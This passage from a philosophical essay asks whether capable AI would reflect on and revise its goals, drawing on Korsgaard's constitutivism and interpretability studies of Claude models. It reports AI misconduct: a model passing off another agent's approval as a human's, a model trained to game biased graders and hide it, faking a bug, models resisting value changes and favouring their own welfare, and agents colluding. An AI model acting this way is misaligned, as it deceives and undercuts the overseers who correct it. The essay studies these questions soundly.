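The planner can easily be in the second situation. If regulators have a 95 per cent chance of destroying it unless it verifiably adopts the moral goal, keeping its goal scores 5 and changing scores 10, so it changes. This would be good for us, but the planner would have changed for the sake of paperclips, not because it judged them a poor goal.

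Dung considers the objection that humans often revise their final goals. One of his replies is that the human counterparts of a machine's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This reply is not entirely convincing, because people on hunger strike refuse food for a cause, though one could say they never stop wanting to eat. His other reply seems better. The way we build AI may fix its goals by a process separate from its reasoning, and humans may not be made like that.

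To undermine the orthogonality thesis, he says, one would have to show that an agent must have certain goals to have certain abilities. A constitutivist needs the slightly different claim that only an agent who governs herself can plan or learn well.

### What planning and invention require

Most philosophers think it obvious that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks what gives this requirement its authority. She argues that having an end involves committing oneself to it, not just wanting it. Someone who would quite like to speak Portuguese does nothing irrational by missing a lesson, but someone who has resolved to learn it and misses every lesson fails by a standard she has set for herself. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a similar tendency in ordinary thought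 to deny that we are genuinely required to take the means to ends we merely happen to desire.

The argument is strong if instrumental rationality is a norm that someone can violate. If our ends were just our strongest desires, missing a lesson we meant to attend would only show that we wanted something else more, and we could never be at fault for neglecting the means to our ends. So even instrumental rationality, the most modest kind of practical reason, seems to need an agent who has made an end her own.

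But the paperclip planner, like the bakery's cart, conforms to the principle without treating it as a norm. One could conclude that the planner isn't instrumentally rational in Korsgaard's sense, though that conclusion wouldn't help its competitors.

Commitment also helps people stay on course when they are tired or tempted, and a machine working on a ten-year project would need something that does the same. A planner's fixed score is enough, since the planner has no other desires to tempt it. A less orderly system might get some of the same steadiness from a file that restates its task at every step. Neither has committed itself to anything, although the argument that capability requires commitment looks more promising for a machine whose goals conflict.

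Invention may require more than persistence. In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) discusses birds that bend a piece of material into a hook to use as a tool. He argues that an animal that works out such a solution for itself must represent something that doesn't yet exist and combine this representation with its goal. He thinks the best explanation of how it does this includes a *nonconceptual* representation of itself, one that doesn't require the concept "I". Such animals are therefore likely to be self-conscious in a minimal way. In *Cocka-Tooling Around*, Hegarty (2026) argues that Goffin's cockatoos do solve some practical problems in thought.

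Hegarty contrasts these cases with behaviour that evolution or social learning has assembled, where the selection process explains why the parts fit and the individual needn't combine them itself. Much of a trained network's behaviour may be like this, since training selects the responses that work. A planner that invents a new kind of paperclip press is closer to the inventive bird, because it represents a press that doesn't exist and scores what the press would do.

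If we carry Hegarty's argument over to machines, the planner may therefore need some representation of itself. It has to know which arm it can move and what lies within its reach. Representing oneself differs from representing other things, as John Perry's example shows. A shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, and doesn't stop until he realises that he is that person. A machine that couldn't make this kind of connection would be bad at correcting problems it was causing itself.

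This gives the machine self-representation, and perhaps self-monitoring, but not self-government. A bird can bend a hook to reach food without asking whether the food is worth reaching. Hegarty's claim also concerns only what is likely in animals, which have bodies and a good of their own. Engineers can give a machine some of the representations that a bird must form for itself, for example by labelling the machine's arm in its map of the factory.

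### Moral learning and general learning

A machine might also need some moral sensitivity to become generally intelligent. Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) explores this idea by looking at how children learn. By nine months, infants can tell what other people are trying to do. In their second year, they try to help adults, even strangers, who have failed at a task, without being promised a reward. At three or four, children in many cultures question rules they see as harmful or unfair, even when someone in authority sets them.

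Railton thinks these abilities grow out of the same learning that teaches children about objects and language. An infant who refused to trust her eyes until she had proof that they were reliable could never get that proof. Children have to trust other people in much the same way, and withdraw their trust when people let them down. They also need a picture of the world that isn't centred on themselves, because other people have their own goals and information. At two, children solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, but unlike even adult chimpanzees, they can spontaneously join others in a shared task and then share the proceeds.

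Railton argues that if moral and general learning have a common root, it might not be possible to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. He finds suggestive evidence in psychopaths, who, contrary to their popular image, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves. Some manipulative people are intelligent and do well, but they exploit communities that others have built. Railton doubts that such people could sustain a community that was good at gaining knowledge.

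This is probably the best reason to expect morality and capability to grow together. But Railton defines ethical sensitivity as the capacity to detect morally relevant features and respond to them appropriately, and his evidence supports detection better than response. A con artist needs to detect what people fear and whom they trust. To respond appropriately, Railton says, an artificial system would have to give other people's goals "intrinsic weight" when choosing what to do. A planner can model everyone's goals accurately without giving them that weight.

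A machine also needn't grow up as a child does. A language model learns from an enormous body of text that people produced by cooperating. It is a bit like the manipulative person who benefits from a community without helping to build it. Railton's argument would apply more strongly to a machine that had to do all its research from scratch, though even then it might cooperate only with copies of itself. Railton observes that children come to favour people they see as part of their own group. The agents on the July message board also helped one another extensively at the expense of an outside company.

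Railton himself seems to accept that capability could come without moral sensitivity. He wants artificial agents to be able to question the goals people give them on grounds of harm or bias, and he warns that highly capable agents that can't do this would be more dangerous than those that can. The warning would be unnecessary if every highly capable agent could question its goals in this way.

### Goals that nobody has fully specified

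The planner in the paperclip calculation keeps its goal because it has an exact score. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a goal of any real complexity wouldn't be so exact. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves much open. He asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap at first use, or clips nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

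How anyone could do this is an old puzzle, which Petersen calls *Hume's dilemma*. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Yet people seem to manage it. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it. One could say he always wanted happiness, but that goal was too vague to tell him what to do. Petersen proposes that we fill in vague goals by looking for *coherence* among our goals and beliefs. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

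From there he tries to reach ethics:

1. A coherent machine must fit its plans together with those of its future selves.
2. Software can copy, split and modify itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant with the same goals.
3. The machine will see that its human designers stand to it as it stands to its descendants, and will try to make sense of its goal in the light of theirs. It will then prefer *useful* paperclips.
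4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the machine will look for coherence among everyone's goals, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The third step looks weak, because many people know that evolution shaped us to reproduce and still use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. The fourth step also moves too quickly from the lack of a sharp line to the lack of an important difference, since day and night differ in important ways without a sharp line between them. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, and he says that a machine with a goal simple enough to specify in advance would still leave us in serious trouble.

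Uncertainty about a goal doesn't make a machine cautious on its own. Petersen regards one of Bostrom's proposals for teaching goals to machines as basically a system for coherence reasoning. It considers many possible scores and weights each by the probability that it is the right one, so that an action $a$ has the value

$$\sum_w P(w\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid w)\,U(w),$$

where $w$ is a way the world might turn out and $U$ is a possible score. Suppose the planner is 60 per cent confident that only usable clips count, and 40 per cent confident that any clip does. If it runs the factory normally, it makes 100 usable clips, which score 100 on either reading. If it turns the town into clips, it makes 1,000 that nobody can use, which score 0 on one reading and 1,000 on the other, or 400 on average. If a clip is worth the same on both readings, the planner destroys the town unless its confidence in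 the second reading is below 10 per cent. Almost everything depends on how it assigns these probabilities, and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify a good criterion for this.

Engineers can also give machines complicated goals by training them, without programming the details or leaving the machines to reason them out. Dung argues that in reinforcement learning the reward function determines the system's final goal, and that engineers can train systems to excel at almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

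As the examples of the bakery's cart and its porch lamps showed, the goal a network learns may differ from the reward and may also be vague. But a vague goal needn't lead to reflection. Most of us can tell chairs from stools without a theory of chairs, and a trained network might sort paperclips from staples in the same way. It could treat unusable clips as clips even though no one, including the machine, had decided that they count.

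### Settling conflicts between goals

Conflicts between goals are harder to leave unsettled. Suppose a language-model agent runs the factory instead of a planner, and training has inclined it both to fill orders and to keep workers safe. The weight it gives each goal depends on what it has just read. On Monday, after a batch of customer complaints, it weights orders at 0.8 and safety at 0.2. On Tuesday, after an accident report, it weights orders at 0.3 and safety at 0.7. It can speed up the production line or rebuild it.

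| Plan | Orders | Safety | Monday's total | Tuesday's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the line | 100 | 20 | 84 | 44 |
| Rebuild the line | 50 | 90 | 58 | 78 |
| Keep switching between the two | 30 | 15 | 27 | 19.5 |

On Monday the agent starts speeding up the line, and on Tuesday it stops and begins rebuilding. If this goes on, it ends up with the plan that ranks worst by both days' weights. Sharon Street describes a similar case. Her character Hortense, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will cancel it when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

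Goal-content integrity doesn't help the factory agent much, because Monday's goal and Tuesday's goal each give it a reason to resist the other. It can't run the paperclip calculation either, since it has no single score with which to compare keeping its goals and changing them. It would do better on both days if it stepped back and settled on a policy. Bostrom allows that humans may do something like this, modifying some of their final goals to make them less inconsistent. The need for such a policy grows with capability. Shifting priorities do little harm when a chatbot answers one question on Monday and another on Tuesday, but they do much more when a machine runs a company for ten years. This is probably how greater capability would push machines to reflect on their final goals, if it does.

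But the agent could stop the switching in several ways. It could rewrite its software on Monday evening to make Monday's weights permanent. It could toss a coin between the two sets of weights and keep the result. It could average them, giving orders 0.55 and safety 0.45, in which case rebuilding the line would win by 68 points to 64. The company could also fix the weights itself through further training, and it might well want to. None of these methods requires anyone to ask whether filling orders is worth a worker's injury.

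Korsgaard would say that in most of these cases the agent hasn't decided anything. If Monday's weights win because they happened to be in control on Monday evening, one impulse has beaten another. Consistent weights would make the agent behave like someone with a universal principle, but behaving consistently is not the same as adopting a principle because one judges it a good reason to act.

Korsgaard also distinguishes the categorical imperative, which requires only that one can will one's maxim universally, from the *moral law*, which requires maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. The factory agent's conflict gives it a practical need only for something that resembles the categorical imperative. It could adopt a policy of always putting orders before safety and never change its mind. Petersen cites a similar objection from Allan Gibbard,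 who thinks that a Caligula could be thoroughly coherent while seeking to maximize suffering. A constitutivist who accepts Korsgaard's theory will reply that such a Caligula violates a commitment he has as a rational agent. That reply applies to the factory agent only if it settled its conflict by reflecting on principles, and it could have settled it by averaging.

The constitutivist can still point out that a machine will keep facing conflicts between its goals. Averaging works in the factory because somebody has already assigned numbers to orders and safety. In wholly unfamiliar circumstances, a machine would have to work out what mattered, and a general principle would help it with cases that no training had covered. This makes reflective agency more likely in a machine with messy goals than in the paperclip planner. But the principle need not be a moral one. The machine might decide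 to do whatever its operators would approve of or, like one of the agents in the July attack, whatever its peers were doing.

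## What tests of language models show about self-reflection

Language models have messier goals than the paperclip planner, so they are the machines most likely to need to reflect on their goals. Researchers have begun to test whether they can. A model that met Korsgaard's condition would represent its own states, such as a readiness to take risks, evaluate whether to keep them or give them up, and change what it pursued as a result. Someone who notices that he is about to lie, disapproves and lies anyway meets only the first two requirements.

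Most experiments so far concern representation. A few touch on evaluation, and very few look for a resulting change in behaviour.

### Whether models can report their own states

The simplest method is to give a model a tendency and then ask about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights. A model might learn to give a flat's price twice the weight of its garden. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

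These models had information about themselves, but they may not have got it by examining their own states, just as a shop assistant can tell customers what is in stock by reading a list instead of looking at the shelves. Lindsey mentions an earlier study of a Claude model, made by his employer, Anthropic, in which the mechanism that determined whether the model knew of a person seemed to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about that person.

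Lindsey therefore wanted to know whether a model's report would change if the state it described changed. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. He altered these directly:

1. He gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer.
2. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers, $v$, that stood for bread.
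3. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one.
4. While the model answered, he changed its activations $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 concepts. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, noticed the injection before mentioning the word, and wrote coherently. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more yeses, so the injections weren't just making the model agreeable.

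The model still usually failed to detect the injection. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in several open-weight models. In one of them, Gemma3-27B, some internal features respond to disturbances in the activations and suppress other features that make the model answer "no" by default. This mechanism detects a disturbance without determining whether it is bad. Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

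Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on agency. He asked a model to say the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to reply that it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check what it said against a record of what it was about to say.

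This is somewhat like Velleman's agent, who aims to make sense to herself. But she uses her idea of herself to decide what to do, whereas the model was explaining something that had already happened. Its explanation was also false, since the word came from Lindsey.

It isn't clear that introspection improves steadily with capability. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but among the others performance bore little relation to capability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared Gemma3-27B with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The larger model detected injections more often, including when the models had to answer in a rigid format, which suppressed detection in the smaller one. This fits the idea that scale helps, but the models come from different families and may differ in many other ways. Lindsey also finished his experiments before Anthropic released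 Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

### Whether models evaluate what they are doing

A model can write criticism of itself that has no connection with what is going on inside it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore looked for evaluation in Claude's activations. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the words the model will go on to write, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a matrix, $J_\ell$, that turns the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ into a score for every word:

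$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into words, and the other two operations only rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work as a shared store that the model draws on for flexible reasoning, similar to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists think makes selected information available to many processes in the brain at once.

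In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions with no obviously correct answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then made the model begin its answer with the option it had preferred less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the workspace right afterwards, much more strongly than in the same model before its training as an assistant. Yet the model went on to argue for the forced option in 88 per cent of cases. When the researchers instead forced a factual error, or a choice that made no sense for some third person, the model argued for the forced answer only 3 per cent of the time.

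The "BUT" looks like an internal objection that the model didn't act on, rather like the doubts of many agents in the Hugging Face attack. But the objection is that the answer doesn't fit the model's preference, which is different from asking whether the preference is good. The bakery's cart would also register a mismatch between what it was doing and what it favoured if somebody forced it along the slower road, because its expected score would drop.

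Gurnee and colleagues found other signs of self-monitoring. When Claude played a character other than its usual one, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the workspace. The researchers also asked Claude not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying out a sentence. Claude nearly always failed. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers interpret this cautiously, because they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, caused the words to appear.

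In another case, Claude had a second AI agent approve an action and then presented the approval as a human's. Its workspace contained "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it took the action. These concepts show that the model had classified its action correctly, but not that it felt guilty or judged the action to be bad. Someone forging a signature also has to know that it is fake, whether or not they think forgery is wrong.

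A model can also represent its goal without objecting to it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from the biased systems that grade answers during training, and to hide this from users. For example, it tended to put chocolate in recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace even when it began answering unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a comparable model without the hidden goal.

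In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, distinguish making information widely available within a system from self-monitoring. Self-monitoring, as they use the term, means estimating one's chances of reaching a goal, detecting one's errors, and knowing what one doesn't know. They find clear evidence that Claude does the first and "preliminary signatures" of the second. But the paperclip planner could do both fully and still not govern itself.

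### Training a model to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on whether evaluation changes behaviour. They reasoned that if the workspace contains what a model is disposed to say, training the model to say different things when asked to reflect should change how it reasons when it isn't asked to.

Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and asked it a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave the model some principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and had it write a reflection based on them. They then trained the model to produce the same reflection from the task and the question, without the principles. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

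Afterwards the researchers tested the model without asking it to reflect. The first test put the model in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, had faked one, and now had to summarise its progress. The second test used role-plays with hidden instructions, such as a medical consultant told to push traditional remedies over evidence-based treatments. An AI grader scored the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (openly deceptive). They repeated both tests after removing words such as "ethical" and "honestly" from the model's workspace.

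| Test | Before training | Before training, words removed | After training | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest, and removing the ethical concepts undid most of the gain in the first test and part of it in the second. This is good evidence that ethical representations can govern what a model does, even when it writes nothing about ethics. In the role-plays, most of the gain came from answers in which the model refused the hidden instruction and told the user about it. In doing so, it gave up a purpose that somebody had assigned to it, which the bakery's cart cannot do.

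It is less clear that the model was governing itself. Its behaviour changed because Anthropic trained it on principles Anthropic had chosen, not because it reviewed its earlier conduct and judged it deficient. On Korsgaard's view, a child whose parents chose its principles can still become a rational agent, but only if it can step back from those principles and accept or reject them. The experiment didn't test whether the model could do this. The same method would presumably work with other principles. For example, a manufacturer could interrupt a model to ask how it could make more paperclips, then train it on answers that embrace that goal.

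Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how widely the technique works, or whether smaller models have such a rich workspace. So it is uncertain whether the kind of reflection they studied grows with scale.

### Whether models have stable preferences

If an agent is to evaluate what it pursues, it helps if it pursues something definite. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single set of scores could explain their choices. On a common version of this approach, each outcome has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that the model chooses A over B is

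$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose all the spreads are equal and a model chooses A over B 84 per cent of the time, and B over C 84 per cent of the time. It should then choose A over C about 98 per cent of the time. If it usually chooses C over A instead, no set of scores will fit.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more coherent as the models became more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026), summarising such research, adds that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. In some contexts, models also valued their own well-being above humans', and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

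This trend isn't enough to show that a unified agent is developing, since the bakery's cart has perfectly coherent preferences but can't reflect on them. The larger models oppose having their values changed, which is about what Bostrom would predict of any capable machine, whether or not it can reflect. This opposition doesn't count against their being rational agents either, since people with considered principles also object when others try to change those principles. A constitutivist like Street could take some encouragement from these findings, although a model with coherent values could still rank its own well-being above ours.

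Other researchers doubt that these preferences have much influence on behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes a model's *stated* preferences from its *revealed* preferences, which show in its choices. Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences by describing two outcomes and asking the model which it prefers. The paper cites work that tested revealed preferences directly and found them only moderately coherent. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to make models work harder by using their preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect.

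*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), by Slama and colleagues, reports a similar result. Models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If someone said he cared most about forests but worked no harder when a forest was at stake, we would wonder how much he cared.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests a different explanation for growing stability. Earlier models answered questions about risky choices differently depending on the order of the options or the exact wording, while larger and more sophisticated models were much more consistent. Models also became closer to risk-neutral over the same period, so they may be more consistent because they increasingly calculate expected value, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. If so, the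 larger models have become more like the bakery's cart. When a question requires a model to decide which of several norms applies, the model decides afresh in each response, and small changes to the prompt can still change the result.

A model that settles the question anew each time is a poor match for Korsgaard's agent, who wills her principles universally. It is more like the factory agent with its shifting weights, and it might reason well each time without having a policy.

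### A Kantian test of current models

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, asks what a machine would need for the kind of self-consciousness that Kant associated with being able to attach "I think" to one's thoughts. On this view, we usually find out what we believe by looking at the world rather than inward. If someone asks whether I believe the food truck is closed, I look at the truck. My answer commits me to a claim about the world, and I ought to withdraw it if the window reopens. Rousse extends this idea to action. Some desires, such as a wish to learn the drums, depend on our judging the activity worthwhile, and we can revise them when we change our minds about that.

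Rousse turns the part about belief into four requirements for a machine:

- It keeps track of its earlier claims as commitments that it may have to defend or withdraw.
- It detects conflicts between those commitments, and between them and new evidence.
- It has a drive of its own to get things right, so that a conflict matters to it.
- It revises a commitment because something has shown the commitment to be mistaken, and the revision lasts.

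In Rousse's view, current language models clearly fail. They often back down at once when a user challenges a correct answer without evidence, and common training methods reward them for deferring. They also lose what they learn during a conversation when the next one starts. When a model writes "You are right, I was mistaken", the reply is suitable, but Rousse denies that the model has withdrawn a commitment. He calls the first *causal updating* and the second *normative revision*.

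Some of this evidence could change quickly. Developers could train a model to stand its ground, and language-model agents can already save notes and read them later. A model that refused to back down might satisfy a casual observer, but Rousse could reasonably reply that it had only learned a different conversational style. Rousse's argument depends mostly on the requirement that the model care about being right, which is also the hardest requirement to test.

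Rousse's doubts about unity are harder to answer. Developers retrain models, restore earlier versions and run many copies at once, whereas we hold people to account on the assumption that they persist over time and take responsibility for their past commitments. Dehaene and Naccache similarly think that Claude probably lacks any sense of a continuous self, partly because a conversation leaves no lasting trace in it. A system that starts afresh with every conversation also has little opportunity to unify itself in Korsgaard's sense.

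Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a similar verdict for different reasons, concluding that artificial agents can be moral agents in principle but that none yet is. He argues that a moral agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous enough to be responsible for what it does. A machine could meet the first condition by consulting a reliable source of moral judgements, but it would then be deferring to that source. He thinks machines that people design are generally not autonomous, although some kinds of design might avoid the problem. He wrote before the experiments on Claude, but the reflection-trained model seems to illustrate his worry, because it relies on judgements that Anthropic supplied.

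### Whether imitating reflection could be enough

Language models may only imitate reflection. People have written a great deal about stepping back from their impulses, and a system trained to continue human writing will produce similar writing. Lindsey acknowledges that such training gives models a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. Models' accounts of themselves can also be quite wrong. Dehaene and Naccache note that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it did the sum.

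The injection experiments show that models do more than repeat human descriptions of introspection, because a model that only did that couldn't tell when a researcher had altered its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives further evidence by following a model called OLMo-3.1-32B through the stages of its training. After developers had trained it to copy good answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage, which trained it on pairs of answers to favour the better one, produced the ability to detect injections. After that stage, the model claimed to detect an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one.

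The honesty experiment suggests the opposite. Gurnee and colleagues trained their model to copy written reflections, and this training alone changed how it behaved when nobody had asked it to reflect. In this case, imitation seems to have produced reflection that governs behaviour, at least to some extent.

A constitutivist might therefore decide that imitation doesn't matter. Children learn to reflect partly by copying adults who ask them how they would like it if someone did that to them. Korsgaard cares that an agent chooses the principles she acts on, and it seems unimportant where she picked up the habit of doing so. Gudmunsen's view of the mind would support this. He argues that a belief or an intention is just a state that plays the right role, so a perfect imitation of the role would be the real thing. He also doesn't think that a moral agent has to be conscious.

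Rousse would say that a model can do all this and still not revise anything *because* it was mistaken. But human revisions have causes too, so the difference can't simply be that the model's revisions have causes. One possible difference is what the revisions depend on. Someone who changes her mind because she was wrong would have kept her view if she had been right. Researchers can test for this by challenging a model's true and false claims equally hard, or by giving an agent good and bad reasons to drop a task. If normative revision requires only this reliability, current models partly meet the requirement, and better training could make them meet it fully. If it also requires an agent who cares about being right, a model could pass every such test and still not meet the requirement.

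I think the constitutivist has the stronger argument if the imitation is reliable enough. If a machine consistently examined its aims, gave up the bad ones and stuck to its decisions, it would be odd to deny that it was reflecting just because it had learned to do so from books. No one has observed a machine like that. Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected thought about one time in five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually argued for the option it had preferred less. Human writing is also full of people who step back from an impulse and then find an excuse for acting on it, so a faithful imitator would learn to do that too.

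One experiment would test self-government more directly. Researchers could train a model to have a definite goal, as they did with the model that put chocolate in recipes, and then give it long tasks in which the goal did some harm, without supplying any principles or asking it to reflect. If the model criticised the goal, stopped pursuing it and didn't resume it in later tasks, they could remove the criticism from its workspace and see whether the goal came back. If it did, that would show the model had changed what it pursued because of its own evaluation, though Rousse's question about caring would remain open.

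## Why a genuine rational agent might still do harm

Suppose a machine passed that test. It runs the paperclip business, can ask whether its goals deserve pursuit, and can drop a goal because of the answer. Suppose also that Korsgaard is right about what such an agent owes to others, and the machine is therefore committed to respecting people. The protective argument then depends on step 3, that agents with this commitment act on it.

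### The problem of bad action

People do wrong all the time and we hold them responsible for it, so it must be possible to act wrongly. Constitutivism seems at first to rule this out, and so to guarantee step 3. If acting just is willing a maxim that could hold for everyone, then someone who steals a bicycle isn't acting, any more than someone who slides a rook along a diagonal is playing chess. Philosophers call this conflict the *problem of bad action*.

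Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, finds the same problem in both philosophers. They seem to imply that unjust behaviour is only the working of forces inside a person, and so nothing that she does. Both begin by asking what makes an action the person's own rather than something that happens in her. Plato compares the person to a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the man was a soldier following the orders of Sparta's rulers. Similarly, an action belongs to the whole person only if it comes from her reason, the part that ought to rule. For Kant, she must have acted autonomously. Plato then identifies what makes an action her own with justice, and Kant identifies it with universalizability.

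### Why Korsgaard calls bad actions defective

Korsgaard thinks this apparent difficulty is the main reason to accept such theories, because it explains why nobody can dismiss moral standards. In her example, a mansion that blocks the whole neighbourhood's view of a lake may be bad for the neighbours, but that doesn't make it a bad house. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, because houses are for shelter. A selfish builder can ignore the neighbours, but he can't sensibly ask why a house should keep out the rain. Even the most incompetent builder has to try to build a good house, since there is no other way of trying to build a house, and if he builds a bad one he has done the same activity badly.

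In her view, a thief also tries to do what every agent tries to do, but does it badly. His action is *defective*, meaning that it fails a standard that applies to it because it is an action.

Korsgaard returns to the comparison with politics to explain how something can fail this standard and still be an action. A legislature can pass an unjust law by the correct procedure, and a person can similarly govern herself by the wrong law. Korsgaard imagines a woman called Harriet, after a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet has normal powers of reflection and all the rights of a citizen, but she settles every important question by asking Emma what to do. Nobody forces her to, so she governs herself, but she does it by letting Emma govern her. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's selfish person treats his desires the way Harriet treats Emma. He follows them without first reflecting and concluding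 that he should do what he wants.

A machine that always did what its operators told it would be rather like Harriet, a defective agent by Korsgaard's standard, but it might be quite safe if its operators were decent people. So defects of agency don't always coincide with dangers to humans, though some defective agents are much more dangerous than Harriet.

In the *Republic*, Plato describes four bad ways for a soul to govern itself. The lover of honour may be unable to surrender even when surrender would save his city. The lover of money suppresses his other desires because they are unprofitable, and a strong enough temptation can make him lose control. The "democratic" soul gives every desire its turn. Korsgaard illustrates this with Jeremy, a student who sits down to work, goes out for some air, stops to look for a book, gives up the search to have a beer with a friend, and goes home with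 a headache before the beer arrives. These three souls stay unified only in favourable circumstances. The tyrant, the worst of the four, arranges everything around a single obsession.

The tyrant is the character most like the machine that people fear. Korsgaard accepts that his unity doesn't depend on luck. In a footnote, she suggests that he relates to his obsession as a psychotic relates to a delusion, so he can organise his life around it only by losing his grip on reality. She calls this a sketch and says that we still need an explanation of why a person can't successfully unify himself this way.

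A machine obsessed with paperclips need not be deluded, because wanting paperclips doesn't require any false beliefs about steel. It would have good reason to keep its beliefs accurate, since errors would mean fewer paperclips. Human tyrants often lose touch with reality partly because frightened subordinates tell them what they want to hear, but a machine could check the reports for itself. If the sketch were right about machines, it would be reassuring, because a machine that lost touch with reality would plan badly and people might be able to defeat it.

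Several critics doubt that the tyrant is disunified. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book *Self-constitution*, calls it odd to rank someone who pursues power single-mindedly and ruthlessly as less unified than Jeremy. It argues that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. An agent needs some principle of choice to be more than a heap of impulses, but it doesn't follow that she needs the further unity that only a good principle is supposed to bring. Similarly, a republican constitution deliberately separates the powers of government, and it isn't defective just because a constitution must have unity in some sense.

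Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, observes that evil often takes careful reflection and planning, so the people committed to it may be well-unified agents. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, concludes that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil actions and evil people. If constitutivism is sound, these critics must have missed some way in which a tyrant fails as an agent, but they could still be right that he is good at getting what he wants.

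### Two ways to classify a machine that breaks the norm

Suppose the factory needs cooling water, and the only supply also serves a town. The machine considers taking the water, sees that it couldn't will this as a principle for everyone, and takes it anyway.

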